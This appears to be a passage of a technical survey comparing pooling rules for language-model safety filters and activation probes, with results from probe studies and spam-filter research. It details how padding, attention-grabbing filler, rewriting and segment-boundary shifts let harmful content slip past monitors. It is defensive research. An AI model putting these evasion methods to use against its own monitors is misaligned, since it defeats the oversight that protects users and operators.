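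However, the gap in a trained network is limited. Every entry that $w$ multiplies lies between −1 and 1, so no two logits can differ by more than twice the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. Once the gap reaches this limit, more padding always lowers the harmful segment's weight. Training on short texts also does little to widen the gap beyond what those texts require, because among 10 segments a gap of 5 already gives the harmful one 94% of the weight. An attacker may not even need much padding, because the attention logit and the harm score come from separate parts of the network, so some harmless filler may receive a high attention logit.

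Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a simpler relative of attention, which they call softmax-weighted-sum pooling. It computes the weights from the scores themselves:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ has the opposite effect to $r$ in log-sum-exp, so a small $\alpha$ gives nearly the maximum and a large one gives nearly the mean. In the example, the derivation above applies with $g = 0.93/\alpha$. The score falls from 0.22 to 0.02 with $\alpha = 1$, from 0.88 to 0.11 with $\alpha = 0.2$, and only from 0.95 to 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.1$. A designer who knows the longest output the filter will receive can therefore choose a low enough temperature, which isn't possible when the network learns the gap.

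### Pooling representations instead of scores

All the results above come from pooling scores. The alternative is to pool the representations $h_i$ into one vector and have a classifier score it. Ilse et al. do this with attention, using $\sum_i a_i h_i$ as the pooled vector.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, classify text methods by the stage at which they combine segments. A system can join the texts before the network processes them, which makes it a whole-output scorer. It can also combine the segments' representations, their scores, or both in a hybrid.

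Representations contain more information than scores. One paragraph might name a dangerous compound and another might describe a procedure without naming anything. Both could get low scores, and no rule for pooling those scores can recover the connection between the paragraphs, but a classifier that receives a combined vector might detect it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on tweets, pooling representations was better for judging the whole bag, and pooling scores was better for finding the offensive tweets in it.

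The extra information makes padding more dangerous, even with max pooling. Max pooling of representations takes the maximum across segments separately for each entry of the vector. Suppose one entry measures how much a segment resembles a chemical procedure and another how much it resembles fiction, and the classifier computes its logit as 4 times the first minus 3 times the second. A harmful text with entries of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a logit of 3.3. If the attacker adds a short story that raises the second entry to 0.9, the first entry doesn't change, but the logit falls to 0.9. Max pooling of scores can't fail this way, and the designer can rule out the failure for representations by preventing the classifier from counting any entry as evidence of harmlessness.

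With attention the comparison is simpler. If the final classifier is linear, with weights $u$ and a constant $b$, then

$$u^\top \sum_i a_i h_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(u^\top h_i + b),$$

because the attention weights sum to one. Pooling the representations is then the same as averaging the segments' logits. For the example with a gap of 5, this gives 0.93 at 10 segments and 0.05 at 1,000, a slightly steeper fall than when attention pools the scores.

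### Learning from labels on whole outputs

Pooling also determines what a filter can learn when its training labels cover whole outputs. Such labels are often the only ones available. Liu and colleagues point out that social media platforms already have many of them in the form of user reports and bans, which apply to an article, conversation or account rather than a particular sentence.

If $t$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, the usual training loss is

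$$L = -t\ln S - (1-t)\ln(1-S).$$

Training adjusts the network using the gradient of this loss, which measures how a small change in each segment's score would change the loss. If the combining rule gives a segment a gradient of zero, that segment contributes nothing directly to the adjustment.

Max pooling gives a nonzero gradient only to the highest-scoring segment. Training raises that segment's score if the text is harmful and lowers it if the text is harmless. If a text contains three harmful paragraphs, the network therefore learns from only one of them. If a harmless paragraph in a harmful text scores highest early in training, its score is the one that rises. Harmless texts can correct this mistake. For example, if the network starts to treat a cheerful opening line as a sign of harm, training on harmless answers with cheerful openings lowers the score again.

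This sparse gradient does make it possible to train with less memory. In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) split documents into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens. A first pass through the network scores every excerpt without storing the intermediate results that training needs, and a second pass trains on only the highest-scoring ones. With max pooling, this gives the same gradient as training on the whole document, but memory use depends on the number of selected excerpts rather than the document's length. They trained on collections of tweets of up to 882,343 tokens, although computing time still grew with length.

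Jia and colleagues found a more serious failure of max pooling when they trained process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Their labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. They treated each solution as a bag whose instances were the solution up to each step, with "contains an error" as the positive label. The last instance is the entire solution, so a model can predict the bag's label from it alone. With max pooling, the model did this, and in solutions with wrong answers the predicted probability of an error stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The model's ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed.

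A probe on a language model could fail in the same way, because the activation at the last token can reflect all the text before it. If only the final tokens receive useful scores, the probe in practice scores the whole output, despite its max pooling. Benign padding could then dilute its scores, and it couldn't stop a harmful answer partway through.

Softmax-weighted-sum pooling avoided this collapse by giving every step at least a little weight. In a test covering 14 subjects, a model trained only on labels for whole solutions had an F1 score of 46.0% for finding the first error, compared with 49.5% for one trained on labels for every step. The best temperature ranged from 0.2 on one set of maths problems to 0.03 on the 14-subject test. These solutions rarely had more than a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the method works with hundreds or thousands. The worked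 example suggests that longer inputs would be a problem, because padding to 1,000 segments removes most of the signal at a temperature of 0.2, while at 0.03 the rule is so close to the maximum that training again depends mostly on one segment.

### Smooth training and unreliable segment scores

Attention gives every segment a gradient, so it trains more smoothly than max pooling, but it can reach the right verdict on a text while scoring the segments wrongly. Wang and colleagues showed why when they compared five pooling rules for detecting sounds in recordings, using labels that listed the sounds present but not their times. The gradient of the pooled score with respect to an unnormalised attention weight is proportional to $s_i - S$, the segment's score minus the pooled score. Training therefore shifts weight towards high-scoring moments in recordings that contain the sound, as it should,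 but towards low-scoring moments in recordings that don't. The pooled score can then be low because false alarms get little weight, even though their own scores stay high. In one recording with no bus in it, the attention model gave high bus scores to a stretch of about two seconds and put most of its weight elsewhere.

A filter like this breaks the standard assumption because it can call a text harmless while giving one of its segments a high harm score. Liu and colleagues found such contradictions in about 8% of bags with an existing attention method and in 3% with their own. Their method derives each tweet's attention weight from that tweet's harm score, and lets the bag's verdict adjust the individual scores. In the worked example, weights of this kind would give a pooled score of 0.94 at 10 segments and 0.47 at 1,000. This result is better than that of attention with a gap of 5, but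 the drop is still large.

The problem seems widespread. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) proposes simple tests of whether a model respects the multiple instance assumption, and reports that the five models on which most later deep-learning work builds do not respect it. One danger is that a safety filter able to violate the assumption may learn to treat certain harmless material as evidence that the whole text is harmless. An attacker could then add that material as padding.

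Linear softmax has a more suitable gradient. In a harmful text, it raises scores above $S/2$ and lowers those below, which pushes each segment towards a clear verdict. Wang and colleagues, who also tested attention and max pooling, recommend it for finding where a sound occurs.

Noisy-or is much worse on long sequences. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained speech recognisers from labels that listed only which speech sounds each recording contained. With noisy-or, more than 90% of the output was wrong, compared with about 41% for max pooling. In one recording of 130 frames, a sound that was present scored only about 0.02 in every frame. Noisy-or combined these scores into 0.93 for the whole recording, so the loss was already small and provided little training signal for locating the sound.

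A designer doesn't have to use the same rule in training and in deployment. He and colleagues train their probe on a top-k mean of window scores, but at deployment they use a running average,

$$\hat z_t = \gamma \bar z_t + (1-\gamma)\hat z_{t-1},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the latest window's average logit and $\gamma = 0.1$. After 22 tokens everything earlier has less than 10% of the weight, so a long harmless opening has almost no direct effect on the average by the time a harmful passage is under way. If the operator blocks the output whenever the running average crosses a threshold, the filter is again taking a maximum over local averages. This combination of smooth training with a maximum at deployment is attractive, but it works only if the individual segment scores are good, which a low training loss on whole texts doesn't guarantee.

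### Shortcuts

A network trained with only bag-level labels may give high scores to words that merely tend to accompany harm. In *MIL-Decoding*, Zhang and Wan (2023) trained a network to give each token a toxicity score from labels on entire online comments, and used it to steer a language model away from toxic words. The network scored insults highly, but it also gave raised scores to the tokens next to them. In one sentence it gave a high score to "ucker", a fragment of the name Tucker, probably because those letters often appear in swear words. A filter that used max pooling on these scores could block a harmless text because of one such fragment.

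He and colleagues found a similar problem in probes that detect requests about biological and chemical weapons. The existing probes raised false alarms on legitimate scientific questions that contained technical terms, even when the training data included many harmless scientific texts. They blame pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict. Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and, during training, penalises uneven window scores in harmless exchanges.

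On chemical tests with three language models, the top-8 mean alone improved results by one to two points on a measure that emphasises low false positive rates. This gain is modest compared with the variation between training runs, which was nearly three points in one case. The rule may not require several independent pieces of evidence. The windows are 16 tokens long and start at every token, so one extreme token raises the scores of 16 windows and can supply all of the top eight. Requiring the windows not to overlap would test the idea more directly. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

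Jia and colleagues' theory of their pooling rule helps to explain when shortcuts arise. They prove that at a low enough temperature, essentially only the correct segment labels minimise the expected loss. The proof limits the size of a bag and assumes that no kind of harmless segment is overwhelmingly more common in harmful bags than in harmless ones. This assumption fails if nearly every harmful text in a training set includes the disclaimer "for educational purposes only" and no harmless text does, and nothing in the labels then shows that the disclaimer is harmless. A developer can fix this problem by adding harmless texts with the same disclaimer, but only after noticing it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

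Even so, a network can learn a good deal about passages from labels on whole texts. Cadigan and colleagues trained a model on stories that carried warnings about content such as violence, abduction or racism, and tested it on individual passages. The model was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the general-purpose language model Mixtral 8x7B. They didn't check whether the test passages came from stories in the training set, so the 70.9% figure may be somewhat too high.

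The same method did poorly on individual items when the label described only the collection as a whole. A model trained on the political leaning of news outlets reached an F1 score of 0.87 on new outlets but only 0.39 on single articles. A biased newspaper publishes many neutral articles, so its label is weak evidence about any one of them. This suggests that a user ban is a worse training label for a segment scorer than a report about one message.

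### How the rules compare

The second column of this table gives the worked example's scores at 10 and 1,000 segments. The third is for the case where harmless segments vary in score, as they do in practice.

| Pooling rule | Effect of padding on the harmful text | Harmless text as it gets longer | Training from labels on whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 → 0.02 | Settles near the average segment score | Smooth, but also raises harmless segments in harmful texts |
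| Max | 0.95 → 0.95 | Tends to rise | Difficult; adjusts one segment per text |
| Top-5 mean | 0.21 → 0.21 | Tends to rise, but one odd segment matters less | Easier than max; adjusts five segments |
| Noisy-or | 0.96 → 1.00 | Rises towards 1 even when every score is low | Poor on long texts |
| Log-sum-exp ($r = 10$, with $1/n$) | 0.72 → 0.27 | Settles above the average | Smooth; favours high-scoring segments |
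| Linear softmax | 0.80 → 0.06 | Settles above the average | Smooth; separates high from low scores |
| Softmax-weighted sum ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 0.88 → 0.11 | Settles above the average | Smooth, but needs a well-chosen temperature |
| Attention or gated attention (gap of 5) | 0.90 → 0.14 | Settles at a weighted average that can hide high scores | Smooth, but segment scores can be unreliable |
| Max over means of 5 segments | 0.21 → 0.21 | Tends to rise, but isolated high scores matter less | Adjusts one window per text |

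## Does max pooling resist padding better than attention pooling?

On very long prompts, max pooling misses far fewer attacks than attention pooling but flags many more harmless prompts. Taking the maximum over short windows keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the false alarms. The best evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who compared several kinds of probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Probes for Gemini on very long prompts

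These probes detect cyber-attack requests in the user's prompt and don't check the model's answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about output filters. Most of the probes take activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini, pass each token's activations through a small neural network, and pool the results into one score. The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all single short prompts.

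The long test prompts are a direct test of padding. For each short coding request, the researchers asked Gemini for related GitHub repositories and added their code before or after the request until the prompt neared the model's limit of about a million tokens. They padded attack requests in a similar way, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

They trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on a validation set. They also used this set to choose the thresholds. The validation prompts were short, so the thresholds suit short text.

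This table shows the results for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge the whole text. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 1.1 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention in training, max in use | 8.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
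| Max in training and in use | 15.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Max over ten-token attention windows | 8.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Padding almost disabled the mean and attention probes. In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. These results contradict their description of attention as "overtriggering" on long contexts, which would mean too many false alarms.

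The formula for attention weights predicts a failure of this kind. Suppose an attack request is 100 tokens long, and each of its tokens has an attention logit 5 higher than a filler token's. The request gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The logit gap would have to rise from 5 to 11.9 to bring the request's share back to 94%, and training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap.

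The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, so attention pooling can handle a million tokens if the training data include such prompts. This training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. It also doesn't guarantee good results on texts longer than those in the training data.

### Why plain max pooling raises false alarms

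The probe trained and run with max pooling missed 0.4% of long attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% on short harmless prompts to 7.8% on long ones. This is partly because a longer text has more tokens that could score highly. The probe's design probably contributes too. Each of its ten heads assigns a value to every token, and the probe adds together each head's highest value from anywhere in the prompt. Those values can come from ten unrelated tokens hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, so the total can be high even if no single passage resembles an attack. A version with twenty heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, which fits this explanation.

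When the researchers trained a probe with attention and then switched it to the maximum, it did even worse, flagging 44% of the long harmless prompts. This is probably the problem that Wang and colleagues found in sound recognition, where attention let harmless segments keep high scores because it gave them little weight. Switching to the maximum removes the weights and exposes those scores. The high false positive rate also makes the switched probe's perfect detection rate less impressive. If code alone triggers the probe in 44% of harmless prompts, it probably triggers the probe in many of the attacks too, whether or not the probe detects the request.

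The window probe avoids most of these errors. It computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. A one-token window would make this plain max pooling, and a window as long as the prompt would make it ordinary attention pooling. A ten-token window is short enough to fit inside an attack request, so filler gets none of the weight in that window. The probe also has some protection from isolated high values, because each token shares the attention weight with its neighbours.

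The amount of smoothing seems to matter. Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe that uses the highest value reached by a running average of its scores. The average gives half its weight to the newest token, so it smooths very little. The probe missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. It differs from the window probe in other ways too, so smoothing may explain only part of the gap.

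The window probe caught 97% of the long attacks while flagging about 1% of the long harmless prompts, so most harmful requests must have remained recognisable among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. This also reduces the worry that filler placed before a harmful passage could change its activations until they stop looking harmful, which max pooling couldn't fix. Separate results for requests at the start and at the end of the prompt would test this more precisely, but the researchers don't give them.

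### How much depends on the threshold?

These comparisons don't hold the false positive rate equal, and the choice of threshold makes a large difference. At an earlier stage of the work, Kramár and colleagues gave misses only a fifth of the weight behind the table above, which favours higher thresholds. With those earlier weights, the switched probe flagged 3.8% of long harmless prompts instead of 44%, and still missed only 2.2% of long attacks. So most of the false alarms in the table came from a threshold that was too low for long text. (The change of weights may also have changed which seed the researchers selected.)

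The window probe still looks better than plain max pooling. With the final weights, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Even with the earlier weights, the probe trained and run with max pooling missed 3.9% and flagged 3.3%.

The comparison between max and attention is less complete. Attention flagged no long harmless prompts, so an operator could lower its threshold for long text and catch more attacks, but the researchers don't report how many. This kind of adjustment worked for the averaging probe in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, but it is awkward in practice because the right threshold would depend on the length and type of filler, and the attacker controls both. The Gemini results do show that a probe using windows and a maximum can be trained on short text, keep a threshold chosen on short text, and still work on a million tokens,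 which the ordinary attention probe couldn't do.

The test set of long attacks is also small. The percentages for the probes trained on short text fit a set of 231 attacks, where 0.4% is one miss and 3.0% is seven. Even a probe that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%. Results for probes that use the plain maximum also varied widely between seeds. The window probe's advantage over attention is better supported. When the researchers resampled their seeds and picked the best one each time, the window probe had a lower overall test error than attention in more than 99.6% of resamples.

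Some prompted language models withstood the padding even though they judge the whole text, which complicates the case for segment scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better on the long attacks. But the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. As with the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested, some whole-text scorers can handle a lot of filler, but it's hard to predict which ones will.

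An automated search also gives some support for max pooling. Kramár and colleagues looked for better probes with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to edit a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take maxima across the prompt. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. However, the score that guided the search included errors on long prompts, so this isn't evidence that data from short prompts alone would lead a designer to choose max pooling.

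### Attention while the text is still arriving

An output filter doesn't have to wait for the end of the text. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its score cheaply at every token. If $S_n$ is the weighted average after $n$ tokens, $s_{n+1}$ the next token's score and $z_j$ the attention logit of token $j$, then

$$S_{n+1} = S_n + \beta_{n+1}(s_{n+1} - S_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{z_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} e^{z_j}}.$$

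The weight $\beta_{n+1}$ determines how far one new token can move the average. After a long harmless opening, the sum in the denominator is large, so each harmful token moves the average very little. Blocking the output as soon as $S_n$ crosses the threshold amounts to taking the maximum of $S_n$ over time. Padding after the harmful passage can't undo a block, so only padding before the passage can dilute its effect on the score.

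*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested attention in this form at the company Reflection AI, using records of AI agents at work with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. It compared a running attention probe with one that scores each token separately and with a recurrent probe, which carries a small summary of the earlier text forward and updates it at every token. The researchers labelled individual chunks of each record as harmful or harmless, so the probes didn't have to learn from one label for a whole record.

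The running attention probe produced the most false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to about a million tokens. It flagged 1.62% of them, compared with 0.65% for the token-by-token probe and 0.56% for the recurrent probe. One possible reason is that an alarm at any point counts against the whole session, so the running average has many chances to cross the threshold. At a stricter threshold, each probe flagged less than 0.1% of sessions, and the differences were too small to mean much.

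Every method became less accurate at detection as more text came before a chunk, but the recurrent probe remained the most accurate. Alfano and colleagues warn that the longer records also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

A comparison of published designs suggests that developers have found several ways to limit the influence of old text. Anthropic's probe uses a running average, Google's takes the maximum over windows, and OpenAI's uses attention in which older contributions decay. Reflection AI's recurrent probe can learn what to forget. None relies on plain attention over the entire text.

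### Smoothing and the training loss in Anthropic's probes

A filter that acts on its highest score needs accurate scores for individual passages. Cunningham and colleagues tested how to get these scores from labels that cover a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. A loss that treats every token equally pushes the shared paragraph's score towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

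They changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, giving a smoothed logit $\bar z_t$ at each position. This makes it harder for one odd token to cause an alarm. Second, they gave more weight to the loss at positions with high scores:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}.$$

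Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability, $\ell$ is the usual loss for one prediction and $\tau$ is a temperature. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening gets a low score and therefore little weight, so the probe can score it as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the highest score gets the largest weight, and that score is the one most likely to block the answer by mistake.

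The formula resembles the softmax-weighted pooling of Jia and colleagues, but it weights losses during training instead of scores when the classifier is in use. Adding filler therefore can't change the verdict by reducing the harmful passage's weight.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes in probes on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards, and set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

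Training directly on the highest score so far did worse than the weighted loss, probably because the maximum has a sparse gradient, according to the researchers. A version that began with ordinary token scores and gradually moved to the maximum also did worse. Like the Gemini results, this favours some local averaging before the maximum. But the exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long, and the researchers didn't report results for padded attacks separately, so the test doesn't show how much averaging helps against padding.

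### Attention often wins on short text

The ranking of pooling rules changes when the texts are short. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules on Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes detect conversations where a bad outcome could do serious harm, such as those about medical problems. They trained the probes on synthetic texts of roughly 20 to 200 words and tested them on six other datasets, where no text exceeded 4,000 tokens.

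Attention, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean did best. Using only the last token consistently did badly. Taking the maximum, either over single tokens or over averages of 40 tokens, nearly matched the best methods on one set of medical dialogues but not overall. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words, while in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough. If so, their task mostly violates the standard assumption, which puts max pooling at a disadvantage.

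They also found that a little harmless context can make the attention probe underestimate harm. Its score could fall when a harmful request came after a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by one for ways to harass people on the street. In another example, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high harm score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", and so classed the text as low-stakes. An attacker may therefore need only a few harmless words that attract attention, rather than hundreds of thousands of tokens.

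Other comparisons on short text also favour whole-text methods or find little difference. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens in 20 policy areas. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Scoring only the last token, which is effectively whole-text scoring, gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean. McKenzie and colleagues found the reverse for the last token, which suggests that the best rule depends heavily on the task and on how the probe is trained.

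*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared max pooling with seven learned or smooth alternatives for detecting false statements in a language model's long answers. On two Llama models, all seven scored within about three points of max pooling. Log-sum-exp scored slightly higher than max pooling on both models, and gated attention did so on one. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention and max pooling differed by only about half a point on public classification tasks, where the training and test texts were of the same kind.

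When the texts in use resemble those in training, the choice between attention and max pooling often matters little, and attention may be better. A developer who picks a pooling rule on an ordinary short benchmark could easily choose one that fails under padding, and would have to test on text much longer than the training data to find out.

### Small changes to existing content

A classifier that resists padding may not resist an attacker who can alter the harmful content itself, and vice versa.

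*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how far a pooled representation can move when the input changes slightly. For $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, the limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean, 1 for a single token, $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ for the maximum and $\sqrt{n}$ for the sum, apart from factors that all the pooling rules share. In experiments that added random noise to images, text and time series, the sum was very sensitive and the mean was stable.

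These limits apply to representations, and max pooling of scores is less sensitive. If no segment's score changes by more than 0.05, the highest score can't change by more than 0.05 either. The mean is even more stable when only one segment changes. If one score out of 100 changes by 0.05, the mean changes by 0.0005. But this also makes the mean weak against padding, because one harmful segment among many benign ones barely raises it.

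*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) tested deliberate changes instead of random noise. The classifiers sorted point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, into 40 categories. The attacker could move every point by up to 0.05 along each axis, in a space running from −1 to 1, and used the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging moves. The researchers trained the classifiers on attacked examples to make them more robust.

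With a standard classifier called PointNet, attention pooling did better than max pooling on attacked objects, getting 22.1% right against 16.1%. Gated attention got 23.2% and the sum 25.1%. Methods that sort the values of each feature before combining them did better still, and the best of these, which the researchers designed themselves, reached 33.6%. On unaltered objects, max pooling was more accurate than attention (80.5% against 73.5%).

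Sun and colleagues attribute this result to max pooling's sparse gradient, which also makes max pooling hard to train on whole-text labels. The result may also depend on how much the attacker knows. When attackers could query the classifier but had no access to its gradients, max pooling and attention were within about three points of each other.

These experiments apply only loosely to text filters, because moving every point slightly is different from adding a million tokens of code or rewriting a paragraph. But they show that a good result against padding is weak evidence of general robustness.

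### Rewriting the attack

Kramár and colleagues also tested rewriting by having Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short attack request into a story that naturally included the request. To make sure a rewrite hadn't become harmless, they had a model check whether Gemini's response was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request.

The mean probe missed 48% of these attacks, the probe trained and used with the maximum missed 45%, the attention probe missed 43%, and the window probe missed 42%. Training the attention probe on long prompts lowered its miss rate to 36%. The switched probe missed only 4%, but it missed 42% with the earlier weights, which kept its false alarms on long harmless prompts to 3.8%. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

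The window probe missed 3% of padded attacks, compared with 88% for attention, but it improved on attention by only one point on rewritten attacks. This would make sense if rewriting changes the activations of the harmful tokens themselves, because no pooling rule can recover a high score when no token has one.

The researchers call this test adaptive red teaming, but in its final form the attacking model got one attempt per request and no feedback. In earlier trials, they allowed up to ten attempts and told the attacker whether each had worked. This was no more effective than ten first attempts made without feedback. Real attackers can try repeatedly, so the single-attempt figures probably understate the risk.

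Alfano and colleagues got a better result with their recurrent probe. When they replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model, the probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had worked against the model without the probe, so had no reason to avoid it. Even then, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

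Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to beat the system that includes Anthropic's probe, and found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate guard model, and the system uses both scores to reach a verdict, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

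## Can a filter be guaranteed never to lose evidence when content is added?

A filter can have this guarantee if the attacker can only add content and the filter meets several strict conditions. Such a filter keeps flagging whatever it flagged before, however much harmless material the attacker adds. In published tests, meeting these conditions has lowered accuracy on ordinary data. Much of the reasoning behind the guarantee comes from spam and malware detection.

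### Good words in spam

The spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied give every word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer can therefore get an advertisement through unchanged by adding "good words", which have negative weights, until the total falls below the threshold.

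Lowd and Meek tested two filters of this kind, called naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers had already used so many of them. Words that were common in public text collections but rare in spam worked much better. With the best collection for each filter, adding 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past maximum entropy. A spammer who could send the filter 60,000 to 70,000 test messages needed only 29 words for the same result against naive Bayes, and nine against maximum entropy.

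The only effective defence they found was frequent retraining. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy blocked almost none. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, but this works only until spammers find new words.

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that didn't need examples of the attack, and they tried four ways of dividing an email into segments. Split-half cuts the email in half. Split-term sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking segments. Split-projection represents the email as a list of word weights and projects it onto two prototypes, one for typical spam and one for typical legitimate email. Split-subtraction makes one segment by subtracting the average spam message from the email and another by subtracting the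 average legitimate message.

They then trained a classifier that scores each segment and combines the scores with noisy-or. They sorted 36,674 emails by date and divided them into 11 sets, training on each set and testing on the next. In the test sets, they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages. The table shows the percentage of spam that each filter caught at 90% precision.

| Filter | No good words | 500 good words |
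|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| Split-half | 97.2 | 67.3 |
| Split-projection | 93.8 | 60.7 |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4 | 56.5 |
| Logistic regression, whole email | 98.6 | 56.7 |
| Support vector machine, whole email | 98.4 | 53.1 |
| Naive Bayes, whole email | 98.4 | 50.0 |

Only half of the spam contained good words, so a recall near 50% means that the filter missed nearly all of the padded messages. Split-subtraction did no better than ordinary logistic regression, even though it is formally a multiple instance method. Segments help only if they separate the added material from the original, and split-subtraction probably didn't help because it computes both of its segments from the whole message, so the good words affect both.

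Split-term does this well, but it isn't immune. When the researchers padded every spam message with all the good words the filter used, its recall fell to 74%. They considered all the filters defeated at that point, although recall for the three whole-email filters was far lower, at below 6%.

They also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate-looking segments. Adding good words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 75.7%, even without an attack. Legitimate words evidently help a filter recognise legitimate email, so a filter that ignores them performs worse.

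Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer can defeat split-half by choosing where to put the good words. In one test they inserted three good words before and after every six words of spam, so both halves contained plenty of them. Recall fell to 50.6%, compared with 67.3% when the same number came at the end. A long block at the end can also work. If a spammer adds 500 good words to a 100-word advertisement, the cut falls after word 300, and the first half contains 200 good words along with the advertisement.

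### When adding content can't lower the score

Let $S$ be the set of segments in an output, $A$ any set of added segments, and $f$ the filter's score. A filter is monotone if

$$f(S \cup A) \ge f(S)$$

for every $S$ and $A$. If the original output scores above the threshold, the padded one does too, so padding can't change the verdict from harmful to harmless.

Max pooling over independently scored segments has this property. Suppose the filter gives each segment $x$ a score $s(x)$ that depends only on $x$, and $f(S)$ is the highest of these scores. Then

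$$f(S \cup A) = \max\Big(f(S),\ \max_{a \in A} s(a)\Big) \ge f(S).$$

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses $A$, so it holds for any amount of padding, even if the attacker knows every detail of the filter.

Some other pooling rules are also monotone. Noisy-or is monotone because a new segment can't lower the probability that at least one segment is harmful. A top-$k$ mean with a fixed $k$ is monotone if the filter counts missing segments as zeros. Mean and attention pooling are not monotone, since a low-scoring segment can pull the average down. But a monotone rule isn't necessarily a good one. A filter that flags everything is monotone, and noisy-or comes close to flagging everything on long texts.

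### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that every original segment is still there after the attack. If segments have a fixed length, adding text can break this assumption even when the attacker keeps every harmful word. Suppose a filter cuts text into 128-word segments and a harmful passage occupies words 11 to 110. If the attacker puts 68 words in front of it, the passage moves to words 79 to 178, and the cut after word 128 divides it in half. The original segment no longer exists, and the two segments that now contain the halves may both score lower than it did.

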